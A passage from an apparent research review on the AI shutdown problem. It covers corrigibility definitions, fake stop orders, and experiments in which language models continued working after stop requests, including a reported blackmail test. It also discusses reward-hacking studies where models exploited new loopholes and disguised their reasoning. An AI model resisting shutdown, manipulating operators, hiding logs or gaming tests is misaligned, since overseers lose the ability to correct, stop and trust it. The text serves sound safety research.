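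Honest reporting can also make a press more likely, because an agent that admits to a serious fault may cause its own shutdown. In Thornley's statement of the shutdown problem, agents should not try to cause a press. Thorstad drops that requirement, arguing that it may be good for an agent to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to a catastrophe. Thorstad also applies the remaining requirements only in specified circumstances, because the desirable behavior may vary between them. That is sensible, but a designer then has to specify the circumstances.

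### Orders that may be fake

If an agent obeys every stop order, anyone who can get a message to it can stop it. Biyani and colleagues tested this by planting fake stop orders in files and query results that models read while working on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped on 26 of 32 fake orders. Anthropic's Fable 5 stopped on one, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B on none.

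The models that resisted fake orders were also more likely to ignore real ones. When the models couldn't check where a real order came from, Qwen failed to comply 47.5% of the time on the same set of tasks, and Fable 5 failed 23.0% of the time. When they could verify a signature on the order, those rates were 11.7% and zero. The two conditions aren't perfectly comparable, because the runs without signatures tested one point in each session instead of ten. It also isn't clear how much of the non-compliance was due to doubt. In 77% of the non-compliant responses without signatures, across both sets of benchmark tasks, the model kept working without refusing or asking for a delay.

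An agent that ignores a fake shutdown order isn't using a route around shutdown, because the shutdown button is meant only for authorized people. But an agent could avoid shutdown by asking for one more proof of identity each time. A usable definition would have to say how much proof is enough and require the agent to shut down once it has that proof. Some models in the experiment didn't meet that requirement, because they verified the order and still didn't comply.

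The amount of proof required to stop an agent should depend on how much harm a mistaken stop would do. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) compares AI agents with older machines such as escalators. Anyone may press an escalator's red stop button without permission or expertise because stopping is generally safe, although a sudden stop can injure riders. By the same reasoning, a coding agent should probably stop on weak evidence if it can resume the next day without loss. An agent controlling a chemical process should probably require stronger evidence if an abrupt stop could be dangerous.

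### Comparing an act with doing nothing

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) defines interference by its effect on the off switch. One part of the proposed agent's utility function compares the predicted chance that the switch will work after an act with the chance if the agent had done nothing, and penalizes any difference. The agent is therefore penalized for removing the switch's wire even if nobody listed that act, but not for good work or accurate reassurance, which leave the switch working.

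This covers unlisted acts only as far as the agent can predict their effects on shutdown. The agent that exhausted the computer's memory would avoid a penalty unless it foresaw the effect on the shutdown program. The score also counts changes in both directions, so it penalizes an agent for repairing a broken switch. Soares and colleagues, however, want a corrigible agent to repair broken safety measures, or at least tell someone about them.

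The formal definition of corrigibility in the same paper has more parts. It forbids the agent from disabling, hiding or pressing the switch, and from raising the expected loss of human control above what doing nothing would cause. In the model, the designers set how much each act raises the loss of control, so the last part won't rule out an act they haven't thought of or have misjudged, even though it looks general enough to cover everything else.

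### Asking whether the system has stopped

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) centers its definition on the outcome of a shutdown request. The example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking for as long as possible. It can steer the conversation so that the user doesn't ask it to stop. If the user asks anyway, it can open a new chat window and carry on.

Their model has five steps in a causal chain. The agent acts, the human either requests shutdown or doesn't, the agent acts again, the system either shuts down or keeps running, and the human ends up better or worse off. The human's request is H, with H = 0 meaning "shut down". The result is S, with S = 0 meaning that the system and any subagents have shut down. An agent is obedient if

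P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

The "do" stands for an intervention, so the formula evaluates what would happen if somebody made the request, even if the agent has arranged things so that nobody will. An agent can't pass by preventing the request or by shutting itself down while its subagents carry on. The model separates the agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself, so it can represent an agent that wants to stop but has already built something that will keep running.

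The formula doesn't list specific acts, so it covers any way of blocking a request, including ways nobody has thought of. But designers have to choose H carefully. If H is the physical press of a button, an agent that locks the room still satisfies the formula, because a press would work if anyone could reach the button. H has to be the person's decision to stop the agent, so that an agent violates the formula if it locks the room or cuts the wire.

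An agent that talks the operator out of requesting shutdown still passes, because a request would work if the operator made one. Carey and Everitt therefore add two conditions. The human must be vigilant, requesting shutdown whenever stopping is better on average than continuing, given the available information. The agent must be cautious, meaning that shutting it down would on average leave the human at or above a neutral level of zero. Caution deals with agents like the hospital scheduler, which make themselves indispensable so that a sensible person never asks them to stop.

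They call an agent "shutdown instructable" if it is obedient, ensures vigilance and is cautious, and they prove that such an agent gives the human an expected value of at least zero. Whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, a vigilant human asks the agent to stop, and an obedient agent does. The human therefore does at least as well as under shutdown, and caution ensures that shutdown has a value of at least zero.

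That guarantee is useful but still leaves room for manipulation. Carey and Everitt give the example of an agent that cures cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power. Because the outcome is good overall, a vigilant human lets the agent continue. They say that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance can't avoid shutdown by withholding information, but their formula seems to allow some withholding too, because it evaluates the human's decision using the information the human has.

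Suppose an agent's work is worth +10 in nine cases out of ten and −50 in the tenth, stopping is worth 0, and the logs show which case it is. An operator who reads the logs stops the agent in the bad case, for an expected value of 9. If the agent always deletes the logs, continuing is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50, or 4, on average. That is more than stopping is worth, so the operator has no reason to request a shutdown and still counts as vigilant. The agent is also obedient and cautious, yet it has reduced the chance of a shutdown from 10% to zero and the operator's expected value from 9 to 4.

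Vigilance and caution also depend on the human's true utility function. If designers had that function, they could give it to the agent and would need a shutdown button much less. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this and suggest approximations, such as having AI advisors debate a plan, or training agents to prefer small and reversible effects.

Obedience doesn't depend on human values in this way. If designers can define shutdown, they can forbid every route that breaks the connection between a person's decision and the agent's stopping. Routes that change the decision itself are harder to forbid, because a definition has to distinguish a person who has changed their mind for good reasons from one who has been misled.

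### What counts as stopped

Stopping is easy to define for a program on one computer, which can save its state to disk and turn off the power. Soares and colleagues contrast this with an agent that has begun to construct a building. Dropping control of its heavy machinery at once may endanger people nearby, but if it has to take down what it has built, parts of the agent must stay active for hours or days. They also worry that the agent could follow the wording of a shutdown rule about disposing of dangerous materials in a harmful way.

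Work that an agent has delegated may also continue after the agent is shut down. For agents under test, *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) calls for protected records of all the work each agent starts or delegates, including scheduled tasks. It also calls for an independent verifier to check for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access after a shutdown. Saved instructions and changed settings can affect other programs after the agent has stopped. Shutdown may not be able to undo changes the agent has already made to another organization's system or retrieve information it has sent out.

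A very strict definition of stopping could also cause trouble. Arbital's *AI alignment* describes a shutdown goal that has an AI switch itself off harmlessly, without creating subagents to make absolutely sure it stays off. An agent that wants to be certain it has stopped has a reason to leave such subagents behind as guards. Soares and colleagues have a similar worry about an agent that spends valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down if asked.

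Lawmakers haven't settled the matter either. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk systems "in a safe state", but Perez notes that it doesn't define a safe state. Of the forty AI governance instruments Perez surveyed, seven contain binding requirements about stopping. None fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may run again.

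Shutdown raises a question of fact and a question that is partly about values. The factual question is whether any process, scheduled task or access remains, and a verifier can answer much of it without knowing anything about human values. The other question is what state the agent should leave the world in. It depends partly on values because someone has to weigh the danger of a half-finished wall against the danger of letting the agent finish it. For most software agents today, the factual question covers nearly everything that matters. It covers much less for an agent that runs an electricity network, one of Carey and Everitt's examples of a system that people can't safely just switch off.

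Designers can make the question of values easier by settling it before work begins. Arbital lists "abortable plans", which people can undo or change so that they have little further effect. A builder could accept only construction plans that leave the site safe to abandon at the end of every hour. This rule is an allow-list for plans, and it excludes some faster ways to build.

### What a checker can decide

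Even a perfect definition of tampering would not be enough to determine whether a given agent will ever tamper. Nayebi considers an agent whose values an attacker may have overwritten, so nobody can assume anything about its design. Nayebi proves that no program can correctly determine in finite time, for every possible agent and environment, whether there is any chance that the agent will ever violate corrigibility.

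The proof uses the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish. For any program, one can build an agent that runs it in isolation, disables the shutdown button if the program finishes, and otherwise does nothing. A checker that could always tell whether such an agent would disable the button could also tell whether any program would finish, so no such checker can exist.

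The agent in the proof commits a single, clearly defined violation, so the result doesn't depend on gaps in a list. Even with a complete deny-list, no one can determine in advance, for every possible agent, whether it will ever attempt a listed act. The result doesn't rule out a complete list, or a filter that blocks a listed act when the agent attempts it.

This result is more awkward for allow-lists, at least if they let agents run code. Designers might want a rule that permits any program that will never disable the button, but no automatic check can apply that rule correctly to every program. It has to reject some harmless programs, approve some harmful ones, or sometimes give no answer. Rejecting programs whenever there is doubt is cautious, but it again makes the agent less useful.

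Some agents are still easy to check, such as one that can only play tic-tac-toe. Melo and colleagues emphasize that their similar impossibility result concerns arbitrary systems and leaves room for systems built from proven parts. Nayebi suggests restricting the kinds of agent people build, accepting statistical guarantees, or relying on layers of incentives, detection and response. The same limit applies when overseers use other AI systems to help them. In one such method, two AIs debate a question in front of a judge, and Nayebi shows that neither this nor the other current proposals can certify safety without a time limit.

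The question becomes decidable with a time limit. If an agent and its environment run for a fixed number of steps, with finitely many chance events, a checker can search every possible course of events for a violation. This may take far too long, since 100 coin flips alone have about 10³⁰ possible outcomes. Nayebi therefore proposes a much faster test based on random samples, which can also keep the model's weights private.

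The fast test can distinguish an agent that never tampers from one that often does, but not from one that rarely does. It therefore establishes less than the formal statement suggests, since that statement concerns agents with exactly zero probability of a violation within the time limit. According to the proof in the 2025 extended version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, the test runs the agent repeatedly, adds random noise for privacy, and reports "safe" if the estimated rate of violations is below one in four. An agent that disables its button in 1% of runs would usually pass. Even without the noise, testers would need about three million runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a violation that happens once in a million runs.

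A time limit on the agent itself would make such checks more valuable. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces a system into a final state after a set number of steps. If an agent can't run for more than 1,000 steps, a 1,000-step check covers everything it will do. But the limit also has to apply to its subagents and scheduled tasks, or the agent can leave behind work that continues after the check ends.

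A finite check can show whether an agent commits a listed act within a certain time in the testers' environment. It can't find a route that the list omits or reveal an effect that the environment leaves out. For example, the evolved circuits picked up radio signals from computers in the room, but a simulation would have had no such signals unless somebody had thought to include the computers.

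## Whether training against some routes prevents others

Designers who can't write a complete list of routes may not need one. Today's most capable AI systems learn much of their behavior from examples, and a learner can pick up a general rule from a few cases. If developers train an agent not to tamper with its shutdown button in ten particular ways, it might also come to avoid tampering in ways that nobody trained against.

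Thornley doubts that developers could tell whether training an agent against some ways of tampering with its shutdown button had prevented others. Suppose they give the agent less reward whenever it blocks a person's access to the button, until it reliably lets the person through. They then do the same for threats, decoy buttons and every other route they can think of. The agent may now have a general aversion to tampering, or only specific aversions to the methods in its training. According to Thornley, nobody currently understands these systems well enough to say which. The second possibility is serious because there seems to be no simple formula for what counts as tampering.

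In the worked example with five acts, suppose the developers train against cutting the wire and locking the room, and the agent acquires an aversion that lowers the value of a tampering act by 60.

| Act | Value with specific aversions | Value with a general aversion |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 50 | 50 |
| Cut the wire | 39 | 39 |
| Lock the room | 32 | 32 |
| Talk the operator out of pressing | 84 | 24 |

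If the developers test only the two routes they trained against, both agents comply every time. The agents behave differently once they can talk to the operator.

Developers can get better evidence by keeping some routes out of training, for example by training against eight of the ten routes they know and testing the agent on the other two. An agent with only specific aversions would probably use one of those two, so if it leaves the button alone, that is real evidence of a more general aversion. But the same people thought of all ten routes, so the routes probably resemble one another more than they resemble whatever a capable agent finds later. And if the agent fails the test and the developers then train against the last two routes, they have no known routes left to test with.

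A general aversion may still be too weak, like a penalty that designers set too low. An aversion of 60 stops the agent from cutting the wire when the task is worth 100, but not when the task is worth more than 122. Nobody can yet measure how strong an AI system's aversion is. Under Thornley's Third Theorem, overcoming the aversion may be one of the sacrifices a patient agent is willing to make.

### Which rule fits the examples

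In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, Armstrong hoped that a system patched against breaking vases, vacuuming the cat, using bleach on paintings and obeying orders from someone who is drunk could infer that it shouldn't imprison small children. He points out that even a patch against breaking white vases requires some learning, because the robot has to recognize a white vase in any room and any light.

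The post leaves open whether any set of examples is rich enough for a system to work out most of the other patches people would want. It also leaves open whether the system could learn this without simply learning to manipulate the person who supplies the patches. Armstrong later commented that he no longer really agreed with the post, but didn't say which of its ideas were wrong.

One commenter argued that neural networks tend to learn the simplest rule that fits their data, so a network should learn "don't break vases" rather than a more complicated rule that lists colors. Another replied that this works only when the unwanted rule is the more complicated one. If people reward a system by pressing a button, the unwanted rule "get people to press the reward button" may well be the simplest one that fits.

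Training an AI against some ways of preventing shutdown may or may not stop it from using others. It could learn the simple rule "Don't touch the button or its wiring," which fits any training against the crude routes but permits persuasion. It could also learn "Don't do anything the trainers would notice and penalize," which is also simple and fits every example the trainers could give, but permits any route they can't detect. The rule the trainers want has to separate honest reassurance from misleading reassurance, and that distinction is hard to define.

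However, what counts as simple depends on the concepts a learner already has. Language models learn from a great deal of writing about honesty, sabotage and legitimate authority. A model that already has a concept of undermining someone's authority might need only a few examples to connect that concept to the shutdown button. This is probably the best reason to think Armstrong's hope is more realistic for language models than for a cleaning robot that starts with no concepts.

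### Goals that fit the training equally well

The most pessimistic assumption is that training has no effect on what an agent wants in situations the training didn't include. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) works out what this would mean for shutdown.

They suppose that an agent learns some goal that fits its training, meaning that everything it does in training is the best way to pursue that goal. Several goals usually fit. In the video game CoinRun, for instance, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit this training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

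Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent is equally likely to learn any of the goals that fit its training. They then put it in a new situation where one action shuts it down and all the others lead to states that, like shutdown, it never visited in training. The agent can keep returning to some of these other states.

Suppose the agent values each step's reward at 90% of the previous step's, so that a reward of 1 on every step is worth 10 in total. One goal that fits the training gives 20 for being shut down and 1 per step for remaining in a certain state. An agent with this goal shuts down, since 20 is more than 10. Swapping the two rewards makes shutting down worth 1 and remaining worth 200 (20 per step), so the agent avoids shutdown. The second goal fits the training exactly as well as the first, because neither the shutdown state nor the other state appeared in training.

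For each goal that favors shutdown, there is therefore at least one equally likely goal that doesn't. If the agent has n suitable states to return to, there are n such goals for each one that favors shutdown, so at least n/(n + 1) of goals lead it to avoid shutdown. That is at least half for one state and at least 90% for nine. Having more of these states strengthens the conclusion, whereas proofs that an agent will comply tend to fail when it gets more options.

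The theorem also requires that rewards are never negative, that the agent is patient enough, and that it can't return to any state it knows from training. The first requirement matters because negative rewards can make the agent prefer shutting down even after the rewards are swapped. Suppose shutting down gives −1 and remaining gives −0.5 per step for ten steps, or −5 in total. The agent shuts down. If the two rewards are swapped, remaining gives −10 in total and shutting down gives −0.5, so the agent still shuts down.

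Thorstad disputes the assumption that all goals that fit an agent's training are equally likely. Someone who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time will probably not steal it, because they have learned from other situations that stealing is wrong. Under the theorem's assumption, an artificial agent would be at least as likely to learn a goal that favors stealing the snake as one that favors walking away. Thorstad cites research showing that current models instead learn general features of situations, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases with high though imperfect reliability. Similarly, an agent that has learned to honor some shutdown requests might recognize that it should honor a new one, especially if the request is urgent and comes with good reasons.

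Thorstad is right about the assumption, which Krakovna and Kramar call a simplification and would like others to examine. But the albino snake is an easy case because it differs from other snakes only in color. Routes around a shutdown button differ in more important ways. Talking an operator out of pressing the button looks more like the helpful conversation that developers reward than like cutting a wire. An agent that refuses to cut the wire but tries to dissuade the operator may be generalizing well from most of its training.

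Thorstad also replies to Thornley that developers need to train an aversion to tampering into their agents only if those agents would otherwise tend to cause catastrophes and resist requests to stop. Like Thorstad's other objections, this is a stronger argument against forecasts of catastrophe than against worries about ordinary shutdowns.

There is also evidence that models generalize in ways their trainers don't expect. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for training data that looks ordinary but changes a model's behavior in some unrelated area. The search found 6,575 such datasets of only about 150 examples each, covering eight kinds of behavior, including resisting shutdown. It used a small model, but many of the datasets had the same effect on larger models and on models from other families.

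Ye and colleagues then showed 64 datasets to machine learning researchers and asked them to predict a behavior that each would produce. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, when guessing would have given 50%. A leading language model was right in 86%. The datasets came from a deliberate search, and some of the effects may be small, so they don't show how often ordinary training makes a model resist shutdown. But the researchers' predictions show that people can't reliably judge how training will generalize by reading the training data. Having another model screen the data might help.

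### Telling models to allow shutdown

*Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports one of several experiments on whether models allow a shutdown that would interrupt their work. According to Thorstad's summary, the researchers gave thirteen models a series of math problems, and each model had to run a command to get the next one. Partway through, the model received a notice that the next use of the command would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

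The researchers then added a plain instruction to allow shutdown, which reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When they specified that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. When they gave shutdown priority over every other instruction, the rate fell to 2%.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind, thought the models might simply have been unsure which instruction to follow. Their 2025 write-up, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, describes a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to submit its answers at the end, so complying with the shutdown meant failing the task. The researchers ran each version 1,000 times.

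| What the researchers told the model | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes priority over everything else, with an explanation of how to comply | 100% |
| The same, plus that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but the shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

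OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs each.

The 7% in the first row is the share of runs in which the model complied immediately. Google DeepMind counted all other runs as failures, but in these the model often just tried to save its work or submit its answers early. In some runs after the first warning, it interfered with the shutdown mechanism. It also seems to have suspected a puzzle, since it wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge in 33% of the failures in the first version and 89% in the second.

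Google DeepMind concluded that ambiguous instructions explain the resistance better than a survival drive. The last row of the table is good evidence for this, because a model that valued its own survival would presumably still value it after finishing its math problems. But the nearest unblocked strategy problem doesn't require a survival drive, and the coffee robot has none. The models often fail to comply when shutdown would spoil the task and always comply when the task is over, as that argument predicts.

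A commenter on the write-up similarly objected that explicit instructions strongly influence current models, so developers can probably patch each unwanted behavior with one, but an instruction about shutdown won't stop the same kind of reasoning from leading to another unwanted act. An investigator replied that task-specific reasoning and a habit of following instructions were enough to explain everything observed in the experiment. The investigator thought a more general tendency was possible but no longer regarded the experiment as evidence for it.

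Thorstad uses these results to argue that the findings of Schlatter and colleagues give little support to fears of catastrophe, since they come from one study of one harmless task, most of the lasting resistance came from one model, and clearer instructions removed resistance elsewhere. Much of this is reasonable, but Google DeepMind didn't test Grok 4, the model that kept resisting. o3 and GPT-5 also resisted until Schlatter and colleagues told them not to, so Grok 4 differs only in how much instruction it took.

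The 100% figures also don't rule out rare failures. A model that never fails in 1,000 runs could still have a true failure rate as high as about 0.3%, and at that rate an agent that receives a million shutdown requests would ignore about 3,000. Google DeepMind doesn't claim that its instructions would work in general, and says resistance might return in a modified environment. It also found that the clearer instructions from Schlatter's group worked less well than its own, so developers can't count on finding the best wording before they deploy an agent.

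### Stop requests during coding work

Biyani and colleagues tested newer models on a much larger scale. They ran 63,000 evaluations, covering seven models, six kinds of stop request and ten points in each of 150 recorded tasks and sessions. A model could respond by stopping, postponing, refusing, or asking for the request's signature to be checked. If it asked for the check, it received the result and could respond again.

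On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, only 17% of non-compliant responses registered a refusal or postponement. On Terminal-Bench 2, 29% did. In most of the other non-compliant responses on these two benchmarks, the model issued its next command for the task, so a monitor that checked only for refusals and requests for delay would miss them. On SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions, 70.5% of non-compliant responses registered a refusal or postponement.

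The first four columns of figures below show the percentage of real requests each model failed to obey, with and without a way to check the signature. The last column shows how many of the 32 planted fake orders each model obeyed.

| Model | SWE-bench, with check | SWE-bench, without | Terminal-Bench, with check | Terminal-Bench, without | Fake orders obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 8.7 | 11.7 | 47.5 | 0 |
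| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 16.0 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 11.0 | 3.9 | 29.1 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 23.0 | 1 |

The models that obeyed real orders most reliably also tended to obey fake ones, so a low rate of non-compliance can mean that a model stops for almost anyone.

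The six requests all asked for the same thing in different words, so the results are also evidence about whether models have learned a general rule about stopping. With the signature check available, Qwen failed to obey 27.5% of the Terminal-Bench requests citing a production incident, but 2.3% of those citing a cancelled task. On SWE-chat, it failed to obey 18.2% of plain requests to stop and 1.0% of cancellations. Without the check, the seven models together ignored or declined 31.1% of Terminal-Bench requests that mentioned a nearly exhausted token budget, compared with 3.1% of those that said a human overseer wanted an emergency halt. In response to one budget message, Kimi wrote that it needed to apply its fix before the budget ran out.

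If these models had a fully general disposition to stop when told, the wording would matter much less. But some of the variation has little to do with resistance. In 46.2% of the classified non-compliant responses to plain stop requests on SWE-chat, the model agreed to stop and then registered a postponement, apparently by mistake. On Terminal-Bench, 38.6% of non-compliant responses described the request as suspicious, a reasonable concern, though the model should then have checked. Models may also differ in which messages they treat as orders.

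The models may also have recognized the tests. Biyani and colleagues asked two other language models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The average estimate was above 0.9 for both benchmarks, even before the stop request appeared. For SWE-chat it was 0.43 before the request and 0.79 after it. These estimates don't show what the tested models believed, but a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would look better here than it is.

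The design also leaves the models few ways to avoid shutdown. They respond to a recorded history, and the researchers block any task commands the models issue, so a model can decline to stop but can't prevent the request from arriving. Biyani and colleagues note that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would score as fully compliant. They suggest that future tests put the shutdown mechanism inside the environment, where the agent could tamper with it.

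### Blocking one route and counting the others

A model that resists shutdown by continuing to work after an instruction to stop hasn't necessarily switched from a blocked route to an unblocked one. To test for that, researchers would have to block one route, leave the model's reason for taking it in place, and measure how often the model takes each of the other routes before and after the block. Suppose a model uses one route in 60% of runs and a second in another 5%. If researchers block the first and use of the second stays at 5%, the patch works. If use of the second rises to 55%, the patch reduces tampering by only 10 percentage points, from 65% to 55%.

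The math-problem experiments don't make this comparison. The models were told to allow shutdown, which forbids every route at once, so the experiments tested whether a model follows a general rule it has been given. Armstrong and Thornley were asking whether a system would infer the general rule from specific prohibitions. An experiment on that question would forbid only one way of interfering and then count how often the model used the others. The Google DeepMind write-up describes several things Gemini did instead of complying, but not how often each occurred, so it can't show whether the first warning shifted the model from one to another.

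Models have used quite different routes to avoid shutdown in separate experiments. In a test that Anthropic reported in 2025 and Thorstad discusses, Claude 4 read fictional emails from which it could learn that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. This shows that a language model can try to pressure the person in charge of the shutdown instead of interfering with the shutdown mechanism. It isn't evidence of displacement, because nobody had first blocked another route the model was using.

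Studies of reward hacking have come closer to the right experiment. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring without doing the task. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained models on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests that had three known loopholes. A second, complete set measured whether the programs worked but did not affect the reward. The pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 86%, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% and then fell to 12%. By the end, about 65% of the solutions were hacks.

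When Beigi and colleagues blocked loopholes, the models turned to whichever ones still earned reward. In another version of the experiment, the researchers switched to rewarding programs that really worked. The visible hacking subsided, but the models kept what they had learned about loopholes. When asked about particular solutions, they could still identify what the flawed tests would miss, and they quickly resumed hacking when the flawed reward returned.

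The models' reasoning also changed during training. In one example, a model first solved the problem honestly, then used a shortcut it thought was correct, and later used the same shortcut while acknowledging that it didn't solve the problem. If training then penalizes that shortcut, a model that knows what the tests check can look for a new loophole more directly than one that found the old loophole by accident.

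Prohibiting the use of loopholes worked only a little better. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), researchers gave models instructions that described three loopholes and ranged from asking the models to use them to banning their use. They then trained four models on coding tasks that rewarded using the loopholes. The bans delayed reward hacking and made it less common, but all four models still learned to hack. Under the bans, the models' written reasoning often hid or disguised what they were doing, and one model described its own hacking as a way to prevent reward hacking.

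In the Google DeepMind experiment, a clear instruction worked every time, but nothing afterward rewarded Gemini for disobeying it. The coding models repeatedly earned reward for breaking the ban, and training gradually strengthened the behavior that earned it. The two results are therefore compatible, and an instruction that a model follows perfectly today may stop working after further training that rewards the model for ignoring it.

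Developers already patch loopholes on the assumption that a model blocked from using one will find another. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a language model of that name, describes how its developers prepared coding environments for training. They removed the leaked solutions they knew about, then had an AI agent search for other ways to cheat. The agent found many that the developers hadn't seen during training and that their existing fixes didn't cover. They repeated the process until the agent could find no more in any environment.

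That procedure is much better than waiting for the trained model to find each loophole, and designers of shutdown incentives could copy it. But if the searching agent finds no loopholes, any that remain are probably too hard for that agent, and a more capable model may still find them.

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) builds the cycle into training. Its simulated institutions have rules that a model can exploit. Whenever the model finds a successful loophole, the system adds a patch against it. Strategies that the patches rule out earn no reward, so the model can keep earning reward from loopholes only by finding new ones. Because the setup directly rewards getting around patches, it is better suited to measuring how well a model can do this than how often it would do so unprompted.

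A comment under Armstrong's post mentions an older case, Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that devised strategies for a naval wargame. Changes to the game's rules served as patches, and Eurisko several times found a nearby strategy that the new rules allowed.

In all of these systems, the score still rewarded the next loophole after the previous one was closed. Whether the same happens with shutdown depends on how developers train their agents. If an agent earns reward only for finished tasks, and stop requests sometimes interrupt it, then every route that avoids an interruption raises its average reward. Training could strengthen such a route even if the agent never reasoned about shutdown. Developers could reduce this effect by leaving interrupted runs out of the training data or giving them a neutral score, but they would also have to detect runs in which the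 agent had prevented an interruption.

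## Removing the reason to avoid shutdown

Patches don't remove the agent's gain from avoiding shutdown, and training against particular routes may not either. Some designs try to remove that gain by changing what the agent prefers. If they succeed, nobody has to list the ways the agent could avoid shutdown. An agent that is uncertain about human preferences also has a reason to allow shutdown, but that reason can fade as the agent learns. Three other designs are meant to work even if the agent is certain of its goal and the goal is wrong.

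### Utility indifference

A fixed payoff for shutting down becomes too low as soon as the agent discovers a better method for its task. Utility indifference, which Armstrong proposed and Soares and colleagues adapted and analyzed, instead recalculates the payoff for each action.

As in their first two theorems, the agent acts once before a possible press of the shutdown button and once after it. Without a press, its utility is U_N, the function for its ordinary work. After a press, its utility is U_S + f. Here U_S rewards shutting down properly, and f is a correction that depends on the agent's first act, a:

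f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

The correction adds the utility the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, and subtracts the utility it expects from U_S. The agent therefore expects the same utility, E[U_N | no press, a], whether or not somebody presses the button.

In the worked example, the task is worth 100 and being stopped is worth 0. The correction changes the values as follows.

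| Act | Cost | Worth without the correction | Worth with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Cut the wire | 1 | 99 | 99 |
| Lock the room | 3 | 92 | 97 |
| Reschedule the work | 5 | 85 | 95 |
| Talk the operator out of pressing | 6 | 84 | 94 |
| Delete the logs | 15 | 45 | 85 |

Each act is now worth 100 minus its cost, so the agent complies. The correction also removes the incentive to reschedule the work, a route that the designers had missed and that nobody told the agent to avoid. If the agent finds a method worth 120, the correction adjusts, so using that method is worth 120 if the agent leaves the button alone and 119 if it cuts the wire.

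In general, the agent prefers whichever of two acts is worth more assuming nobody presses the button, regardless of how the acts affect the probability of a press (Theorem 4). It therefore won't accept any loss to make a press more or less likely. It also still obeys the button. Once somebody has pressed it, the agent can no longer change f, so it does whatever scores best by U_S (Theorem 3).

The guarantee only stops the agent from disabling the shutdown button when doing so would make it perform worse at its task. A robot that can raise its task score from 100 to 101 by using the button's wire to repair the coffee machine will take the wire. Carey found the same weakness in a simpler version of the design.

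Soares and colleagues also prove that before the button is pressed, the agent behaves exactly like one that maximizes U_N and believes that nobody will press it (Theorem 5). This can make the agent plan poorly. Suppose a warehouse robot knows that its owner will almost certainly switch it off at noon. It could finish several small orders by then, or start a large order that is worth slightly more but would take until evening. It starts the large order because it plans as if it will not be switched off.

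### Subagents and the coin toss

The same indifference makes the agent careless about anything else that matters only after a press. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site. The agent could make the machinery halt safely when somebody presses the button. Suppose doing so takes a little time and lowers the value of the work from 100 to 99.99. Suppose also that U_S imposes a penalty of 1,000 if the machinery keeps running after a press.

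That penalty has no effect. If the agent leaves out the stop function, the correction is 1,100 (100 + 1,000), so after a press the agent loses 1,000, gains 1,100 and ends up with 100. If it includes the stop function, it ends up with 99.99. Theorem 6 shows that, in general, the agent will choose an act that is even slightly better for its work, even if the act ruins its ability to shut down properly.

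Soares and colleagues think this will be hard to fix, because compensating the agent for its losses after a press is central to the technique. They note that Armstrong's own version avoids this particular failure but still makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs, so it may take bad gambles.

The agent can also gain utility by controlling when the shutdown button is pressed. In their example, a coin toss gives the agent 10 on heads and 0 on tails, so its expected utility is 5 if it just watches. But suppose the agent first builds an arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so E[U_N | no press] is 10, and the correction gives the agent the same 10 on tails. Building the arm therefore raises the agent's expected utility from 5 to 10 without making heads more likely.

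The effect grows with the size of the gamble. Suppose an agent can take a safe job worth 100 or enter a lottery with a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying 1,000. The lottery is normally worth 1, but it is worth 1,000 if the agent arranges for somebody to press the button whenever the agent loses. An agent that can't reach its button might commit to doing something destructive after a loss so that people press the button.

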